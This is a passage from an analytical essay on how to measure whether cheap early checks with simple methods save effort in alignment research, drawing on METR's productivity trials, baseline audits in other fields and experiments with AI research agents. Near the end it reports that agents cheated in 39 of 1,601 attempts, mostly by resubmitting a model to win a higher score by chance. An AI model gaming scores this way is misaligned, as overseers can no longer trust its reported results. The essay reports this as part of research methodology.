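By-products also make the effort saved hard to count, since work that fails to beat a simple method can still be useful. If a quarter of the 20 avoided weeks would have produced something valuable, W falls to 15 and the example gives a loss of 0.2 weeks. It is hard to say how many weeks of work a tool like the Alice and Bob models is worth.

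Abandoned work should also get credit only for what simpler methods could not have provided. For example, the dataset faults that SAEs exposed count for less because Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar ones with ordinary probes.

Checks also have by-products. Smith and colleagues' disappointing SAE experiment produced evidence that linear probes could monitor deployed models for harmful requests using few resources. They also point out that a failed comparison can become a test for later versions of the method. For example, another group's experiment on making models forget information had already become part of SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. By-products can therefore make a simple-first check look better or worse than the formula suggests, depending on whether they come from the check or from the work it prevents.

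### Why researchers' own estimates are not enough

Asking researchers how much time an early check saved them may not fill these gaps reliably, because they would have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. A randomised trial of AI programming tools shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether they saved or lost time.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial with AI tools from early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large software projects with publicly available code, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

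The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tools or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and each task took about two hours on average.

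Because the assignment was random, the tasks without AI show roughly how long the other tasks would have taken without it. The main result is the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Becker and colleagues adjusted this for the developers' predictions, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. They also asked the developers afterwards how much AI had changed their working time, and asked outside experts to predict the result.

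| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

By these figures, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. The size of the measured slowdown is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the lower end is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had made.

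The developers reported their time fairly accurately. The main result used the times they reported for each task, which Becker and colleagues checked against screen recordings where they had them. On the tasks with recordings, the reported times gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings gave 25%. The developers also had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But they misjudged how long a task would have taken under the other condition.

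One possible reason for the misjudgement is that work with AI felt easier, and people may mistake less effort for less time. Some developers said that it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. But Becker and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the tools reduced effort, and they did not show that lower effort caused the misjudgement.

Researchers who stop a project early are in a worse position to judge the effort saved than these developers, who had worked both with and without AI during the same study. A researcher who drops an idea after a three-day check has no experience of the months that might have followed. They might imagine quick success if the idea had appealed to them, or a long and fruitless project if they are writing an essay in favour of early checks.

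The DeepMind team's verdict on its own SAE work is an impression of how the work would have gone under other conditions. So is its statement that its study of transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro was much less productive until the team had a goal in mind. Both may well be right, and the people who did the work are better placed than anyone else to judge. But the developers in METR's trial were wrong when they made the same kind of judgement about their own work.

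The trial does not show how large the error would be in alignment research, or whether it would go in the same direction. It covered 16 people working on code they knew well, with tools that are now out of date. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing its results about AI's effect to other developers or later tools.

### When the measurements became less reliable

In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools. The experiment covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (from 15% less to 9% more).

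METR considers these data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Some developers left tasks unfinished when not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

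All this probably makes the measured benefit too small, and METR thinks developers were likely getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a 20% speedup after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour large speedups, so it does not present this figure as a best guess. Developers who now say AI makes them faster may well be right, but the second experiment can't show how accurate their estimates are.

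In the second trial, developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Their self-reported times were therefore less dependable than those in the first trial, which had matched the screen recordings. Researchers who run several experiments at once would presumably also find it hard to say how long each one took.

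### Saving time on work that matters less

A survey by METR (2026) shows that estimates of how much AI helps can depend heavily on the question. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much AI increased the value of their work, the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

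METR had expected AI to increase researchers' speed more than the value of their work. For example, AI might let a researcher build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week. But if the display isn't important, the researcher hasn't gained a week's worth of useful work, and they might never have built it without AI.

The noticeable differences between answers to the value questions were more surprising, because METR had designed the questions to be roughly equivalent. One was how long it would have taken to do equally valuable work without AI, and another was what fraction of the value AI contributed. Someone who answered "twice as long" to the first should have answered "half" to the second.

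METR also looked closely at seven people who gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been better at estimating, been too influenced by the trial, or done different kinds of work.

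Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR still considers surveys useful because they are inexpensive and can cover questions that experiments can't easily answer. The only study it knows of that compared self-reports with measured results for the same people and the same quantity is its own trial of 16 developers.

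The distinction between speed and value also affects estimates based on detailed records. In an exploratory analysis of AI coding transcripts from seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that AI let them complete the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit and considers the true productivity gain substantially lower, because people choose different tasks when they have AI.

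Someone estimating W could make the same mistake with a research plan. A researcher might have planned six months of work on a complex method, found in a few days that a probe was enough, and reported a saving of six months. But if the probe had failed, they might have lost interest in the complex method after a month, or joined a more promising project. Even a dated plan and an accurate log of the check would not show how much of the planned work they would have done.

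## What data would settle the question

No known study has measured how much effort early simple checks save in alignment research. Researchers in other fields have counted how often complex methods lose to simple ones and how often papers use a weak baseline. Their methods are useful examples to follow, although none of these researchers measured working hours.

### Counts from other fields

Recommender systems predict which films, articles or products a person will like. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 for long papers that proposed a deep learning method for recommending a short list of items. They found 18, but could reproduce the results of only 7. They then ran carefully tuned simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a person already liked, on the same tests.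 Six of the 7 neural methods did not consistently beat the simple ones. The seventh did, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

The table shows results for one of the six, Collaborative Memory Networks. For each person, researchers hide one item that the person liked. The hit rate is how often that item appears among the system's top five recommendations.

| Hit rate | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
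|---|---|---|---|
| Neural method | 0.807 | 0.687 | 0.420 |
| Best simple personalised method | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.382 |
| The most popular items, for everyone | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.543 |

On Epinions, the neural method beat the personalised alternatives but lost clearly to a list of popular items that was the same for everyone. The original paper had not included that baseline.

An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. These proportions cover only papers that other people could reproduce. Of the 18 papers in the smaller study, the share that failed to beat simple methods consistently could be anywhere from 33%, if all 11 non-reproducible papers would have passed that test, to 94%, if none would have.

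*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed a different field, the use of machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Standard software already solves these equations, so the main attraction of machine learning is speed. Of the 82 articles the review found that compared machine learning with standard software, 76 claimed that machine learning did better.

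McGreivy and Hakim checked these 76 articles against two rules. The first was to compare speed at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal speed. Standard software can run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer, so an unequal comparison could make a method run at low accuracy look many times faster than the same method run at high accuracy. The second rule was to compare with an efficient standard method. They gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, and still found 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one rule.

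A weak baseline doesn't prove that the simple method would have won. When McGreivy and Hakim used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten articles, the standard method won seven times and machine learning won three. They had mostly chosen highly cited articles, so that 70% rate may not hold for the rest. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements, which suggests that auditors of alignment papers should check the most impressive results most carefully.

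Medicine provides a count that comes closer to measuring wasted effort. Fergusson and colleagues (2005) studied trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery, and looked at those run after earlier trials had already answered the question. Researchers can find such trials with a cumulative meta-analysis, in which they add trials in date order, recalculate the combined result after each, and note when another trial could hardly change the answer. The reported number of patients in the later trials also gives a rough measure of the redundant work.

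A similar analysis could order comparisons of SAE probes and linear probes by date. But a trial that is redundant for one question may be useful for another. *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk* recounts that the manufacturer's worldwide marketing of the drug stopped at the end of 2007, after a trial suggested that it might increase deaths even though it reduced heavy bleeding. Later work on SAEs could likewise be redundant as evidence about finding harmful requests but informative about matching mathematical proofs.

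The drug company AstraZeneca offers a before-and-after comparison. It reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 and identified five factors that had decided whether they succeeded. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) lists these as the right target, patient, tissue, safety and commercial potential. The company introduced a framework based on these factors in 2011 and applied stricter criteria early in each project. BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018) reported that the share of drug candidates that completed the last phase of clinical trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

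That is a large improvement, but the framework was only one of many changes. Scrip's *AstraZeneca's Pangalos On How He Turned Around R&D Productivity* describes a "root and branch reform" of a notoriously unproductive pipeline. Some recovery was likely anyway after such a bad period. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) says that the data covered well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and that novel biology would be a better test.

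A success rate also doesn't count false stops, which are projects that were stopped but would have succeeded. Suppose a company has 100 drug candidates, of which 10 would succeed. A strict early test stops 60 of the failures and 5 of the successes. Of the 35 that continue, 5 succeed, so the success rate rises from 10% to 14% even though the company has lost half its good drugs. An alignment group's success rate could likewise rise after it adopted the simple-first norm, even if the norm had stopped projects that would have succeeded.

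### An audit of papers that cite CCS

An audit would be the easiest of these studies to repeat in alignment research. The papers that cite CCS are a good place to start because the PCA result was in print from the beginning. Two people would independently record each paper's date, whether it proposes a new method, and whether it compares that method with PCA on contrast pairs or with untrained probes.

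They should choose the papers by a fixed rule, as Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did, so that cases already known to critics don't dominate. They would also need a category for papers in which the comparison would make no sense, such as those that mention CCS only as background. If there were too many papers to read, a random sample of 96 would be enough to estimate the share with a simple comparison to within about 10 percentage points:

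1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

Here 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the share for which the estimate is least precise.

It would be harder to show that Emmons's post of May 2023 changed anyone's behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of papers that include a comparison with a simple method, the auditors would need about 90 papers from before the post and 90 from after it. The original CCS paper came out only five months before the post, and researchers probably published far fewer than 90 new methods based on it in that time.

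The published papers also don't show when a team ran the comparison. A PCA result in a table could come from the first week of the project or the night before submission. The auditors could ask the authors, following the example of Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, who wrote to all of a paper's authors when its code or data were missing and waited 30 days for a reply. But the answers would rely on memory, and the auditors would have nobody to ask about projects that never became papers.

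An audit could therefore establish how common comparisons with a simple method are in published papers. The fewer papers that include one, the more room a new rule would have to save effort, but the audit would not show how large the savings might be.

### Logs written before the outcome is known

A log that a team fills in during the project would show when it ran the check and what it did next. Before the check, the team would write down:

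- the simple method, the test data, and the score that would count as good enough
- the probability that the simple method will reach that score
- how many more hours the team expects to spend if it goes on to the complex method

After the check, the team would add the hours spent, the result, its decision and the reason, and would later record how the project ended. The log should lock each entry so nobody can revise a forecast after seeing the result.

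*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a similar system for AI agents. Before trying each training method, the agents wrote a short paper that explained why it should work but contained no results. The system froze the paper before training began, and another AI model checked that the code matched the description. A research group could require much less and still keep a better record than any of the projects discussed so far.

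The forecasts would show whether researchers can tell in advance which projects need a check. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A team that gives the simple method a 30% chance scores 0.09 if it fails and 0.49 if it works, and lower scores are better. If simple methods are good enough in 30% of projects, someone who says 30% every time will average

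0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

Researchers who average well below 0.21 can tell the projects apart to some extent. They could skip the check when they are almost certain of the result and spend the time on doubtful cases. A rule that applies to every project would not allow this.

The logs would directly measure the effort spent on checks, including checks that changed nothing. They would also improve estimates of the work avoided. If projects that continue take 1.5 times as long as their teams forecast, a stopped project that was forecast to take 12 more weeks might have taken 18. This assumes that forecasts for stopped and continued projects are wrong by a similar factor, which may not be true. In METR's first trial, developers' forecasts correlated with the time their tasks took. But those tasks lasted about two hours, and a research project can change direction several times.

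Logs alone would not show that early checks cause the saving, because the teams that choose to check early might also be more experienced. Filling in the log could also change what teams do, since a researcher who has to name a simple method on the first day may well decide to try it.

### Randomly assigning the rule

Someone could separate the effect of trying the simple method first from the effect of good researchers by randomly assigning projects to follow that rule. Half the teams would have to spend up to three days on the simplest plausible method before building anything else. The other half would work as they normally do, free to try simple methods whenever they liked. The main measurement would be the number of weeks until a team has a usable answer or gives up.

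The number of projects needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. σ is the standard deviation of project length, and δ is the average difference the trial should be able to detect. Suppose σ is 8 weeks, so that roughly two-thirds of projects are within 8 weeks of the average length.

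| Average difference to detect | Projects in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 2 weeks | about 250 | about 500 |
| 4 weeks | about 63 | about 126 |
| 8 weeks | about 16 | about 32 |

A training fellowship would suit such a trial because many people start similar projects on the same day. If a fellowship had 100 projects in each round and every participant took part, the trial would need five full rounds to detect a difference of two weeks, and a little more than one round to detect a difference of four weeks. But fellowships end on a fixed date, which cuts off the long projects that a check is supposed to prevent.

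The trial would need even more projects than this, because many teams in the other group would run an early check anyway. If 60% of them did, the rule would change the behaviour of only 40% of teams. A check that saves 4 weeks whenever a team runs it would then produce an average difference of only 1.6 weeks, and the trial would need about 390 projects in each group instead of 63. Forbidding early checks in the other group would solve this, but the trial would then compare the rule with an artificial way of working that few people would recommend.

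Teams would probably also talk to each other, especially when they share a supervisor. The organisers could assign all of a supervisor's projects to the same arm of the trial, but those projects tend to resemble each other and so provide less independent evidence. With five projects per supervisor and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the trial would need 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many projects.

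Measuring only time would be misleading, because a team that wrongly drops a good project finishes early, and its false stop would count as a saving. Judges could rate the quality of each outcome without knowing which group the project was in. But if 7% of projects ended in false stops, as in the earlier invented example, a group of 63 projects would contain only four or five, and nobody would know which ones.

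### Restarting projects that teams had stopped

The most direct way to measure false stops is to continue some of the stopped projects. The organisers would list every project that ended after an early check, choose some by lottery, and pay someone to finish them. Without the lottery, people would pick projects they regretted dropping. The organisers would also need to define success in advance, for example as the complex method beating the simple one by a stated margin on new data.

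Suppose they continue 20 stopped projects and none succeeds. Let q be the share of stopped projects that were false stops. As with the shutdown tests, solving (1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 14% for q.

In the earlier worked example, early checks break even when about 28% of stopped projects are false stops. At that point, about 33.5 of every 100 projects are stopped, 24 for a good reason and 9.5 by mistake. If the example's other values are correct, a sample of 20 projects with no successes would be enough to show that early checks save effort overall. One success would raise the upper limit to about 22%, which is still low enough, but two would raise it to about 28%, the break-even point.

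A small sample like this can give a clear answer only if few of the stopped projects would have succeeded. If 5% would have succeeded, the organisers would see at most one success about 74% of the time. If the true share were 23%, as the example's original values imply, early checks would still save effort, but the organisers would see at most one success only about 4% of the time. Their result would usually be inconclusive.

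The main obstacle is time. Finishing 20 projects of 20 weeks each would take one team 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. Shorter attempts would miss methods that need longer to work. The people who continue the projects may also be less skilled or less interested than the original teams, which would make false stops look rarer than they are.

This design would still be the best available check on claims that a group is nearly always right when it stops a project early, and it needs far fewer projects than the random trial. The group would have to record the projects it stops, which most groups could start doing immediately.

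### AI agents as research subjects

AI research agents remove some of the obstacles to testing this, because an experimenter can run the same project many times with and without the rule of trying the simple method first. The experimenter could also save an agent's files when it decides to stop, then let a copy continue to see what the agent would have found, which isn't possible with people.

Chen and colleagues have built a system that could support such an experiment. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about half an hour of training on one processor, and a separate program scored the resulting model on several public tests. Each new attempt began in a fresh session with a file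 of notes on what the agent had already tried, so it should be fairly easy to copy an agent partway through a project.

One experiment closely resembles a trial of the simple-first norm. In 30 runs, agents received a method proposed by an experienced human researcher. They had to implement it faithfully before improving it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, agents chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. Replacing the human's proposal with the simplest plausible method would make this a test of the norm, although with 30 runs in each group it would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

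Chen and colleagues also restricted what the agents could try on one of the ten problems, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the best method achieved.

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
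| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, is the simplest method in the table, and it was clearly not enough. An agent that tried it first and gave up on the problem after the poor result would have missed most of the improvement, while one that followed the norm properly would have spent a few early attempts on it and then moved on to something more complex. The experiment doesn't show how those two behaviours compare in practice, because the restricted agents were never allowed to move on. It also covers only one problem, with one run per condition.

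The agents' methods became more complex over time, though no one had told the agents to start simply. More complex methods also scored higher, but mainly because they came later, when the agents had learned more. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the relationship weakened or reversed. Someone looking only at the overall correlation could easily conclude that complexity caused the better scores.

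### Do existing agents test the rule?

Several agents for machine learning already follow rules that resemble trying the simple method first, but the published experiments mostly test those rules together with other features. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that drafts several solutions and then improves the best one by making a single change at a time, so it can measure the effect of each change. The agent's code tends to grow more complex with each step. The paper's experiments compare the complete agent with other systems, so they don't show how much the one-change rule contributes.

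*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Miller and colleagues, 2025) came closer by systematically varying both the operations an agent uses to write and revise solutions and the way it decides which solution to work on next. The new operations included prompts that adapt how complex a solution they ask for. Together with a more elaborate search, these operations raised the share of competitions in which the agent won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. But the new operations also changed the agent's memory and how it reasoned, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the adaptive prompts.

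There is better evidence on whether simple search strategies are good enough. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that more advanced strategies brought only marginal benefits to agents that kept AIDE's original operations. Across 18 research tasks in *FML-bench* (2026), an agent that always works on its best solution so far came close to the best tree-search agent, which keeps several lines of work open. The simpler agent did better on tasks where many changes improve the score, and broader search did better where few do. This supports the performance claim, though a researcher may need to know something about the task before choosing the simple strategy.

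The August 2026 paper *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* includes an experiment that is closer to an early check. It compares a full agent with a version that cannot take "epistemic actions", which investigate an important unknown without changing the current solution. The comparison uses 15 tasks with one run each, so a single medal changes the result by 6.7 percentage points. Detecting a modest benefit would take many more runs.

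Results from small experiments on agents can also fail to replicate. *FML-bench* (2025), which used eight tasks, found that agents that explored a wider range of ideas performed better. The larger 2026 version found no significant relationship, and Chen and colleagues found none in their own agents either.

False stops are a risk for agents too. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a case in which an agent kept working on an idea after its score had dropped, and the idea later succeeded. A rule to abandon anything that made the score worse would have ended that work.

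### What a proper agent experiment would look like

A better test would give the agents a varied set of projects, only some of which a simple method is enough for. The experimenters would run each project several times with the early-check rule and several times without it. They would record how much time and money each run used, and judge the results on tests the agents had never seen. They would also continue a copy of every run that stopped early.

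Repeating the same project makes the comparison more precise. Suppose project lengths again have a standard deviation of 8 weeks, but repeated runs of the same project have a standard deviation of only 4 weeks, because most of the variation comes from differences between projects. Detecting a difference of 2 weeks would then take about 63 runs in each group instead of 250. The experiment would still need many projects, because 63 pairs of runs on one project would be little evidence about any other.

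A large lab could afford to run this experiment with agents. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, so 20 projects with ten runs in each group would cost about $384,000, plus the cost of processors for training. Paying human researchers for 500 projects of 20 weeks each would cost $60 million.

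The answer would depend on which outcome is measured. When Chen and colleagues had an agent team optimise for a single test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in text, the best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test, but 2% and −12% on two related tests that the team had not optimised for. An early check using only the first test would have been quick but badly misleading.

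Chen and colleagues' longer conversations with the trained models suggest that stopping early can give up little improvement. For the same kind of attack, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking produced an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winning method. For deception, the two methods were about equal. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each problem and offer several possible explanations, but the result is a reason to measure how useful an outcome is as well as its rank.

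### Why the results may not carry over to people

A simple check takes up a much larger share of the full project for agents than for human researchers. In Chen and colleagues' system, every method gets the same half-hour of training, so a simple method takes about as much processor time as a complicated one, and trying it first can't save much. Human researchers are trying to avoid months of work, so an experiment would have to give agents much longer projects to reproduce their situation.

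Agents also start with a clear problem and a way to score their answers. Google DeepMind's team attributed much of its slow progress on sparse autoencoders to the lack of a practical task, a difficulty that an agent with a benchmark does not face. An experiment with agents would therefore provide more evidence about choosing methods than about choosing problems.

Human researchers and agents may also have different reasons for persisting. Researchers can become attached to an exciting technique or need a paper for their career, while an agent that starts each attempt in a fresh session presumably has less reason to defend its earlier work. But agents have their own habits. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach common in the literature. A rule that helps agents may work by correcting such habits, which human researchers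 may not share.

An agent may also follow the rule without doing a serious check, as a person can. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The experimenters would therefore need to read what the agents did before treating the rule as tested.

Finally, an agent's training data may include the result of a famous comparison. A model trained on alignment papers could skip the complex part of CCS because those papers include the PCA result, which would make an early check look unnecessary. Experimenters could avoid this problem by using unpublished projects, or new tasks they had solved themselves. They could then give the same tasks to a smaller number of people to see whether the rule at least changes their decisions in the same direction as the agents'.
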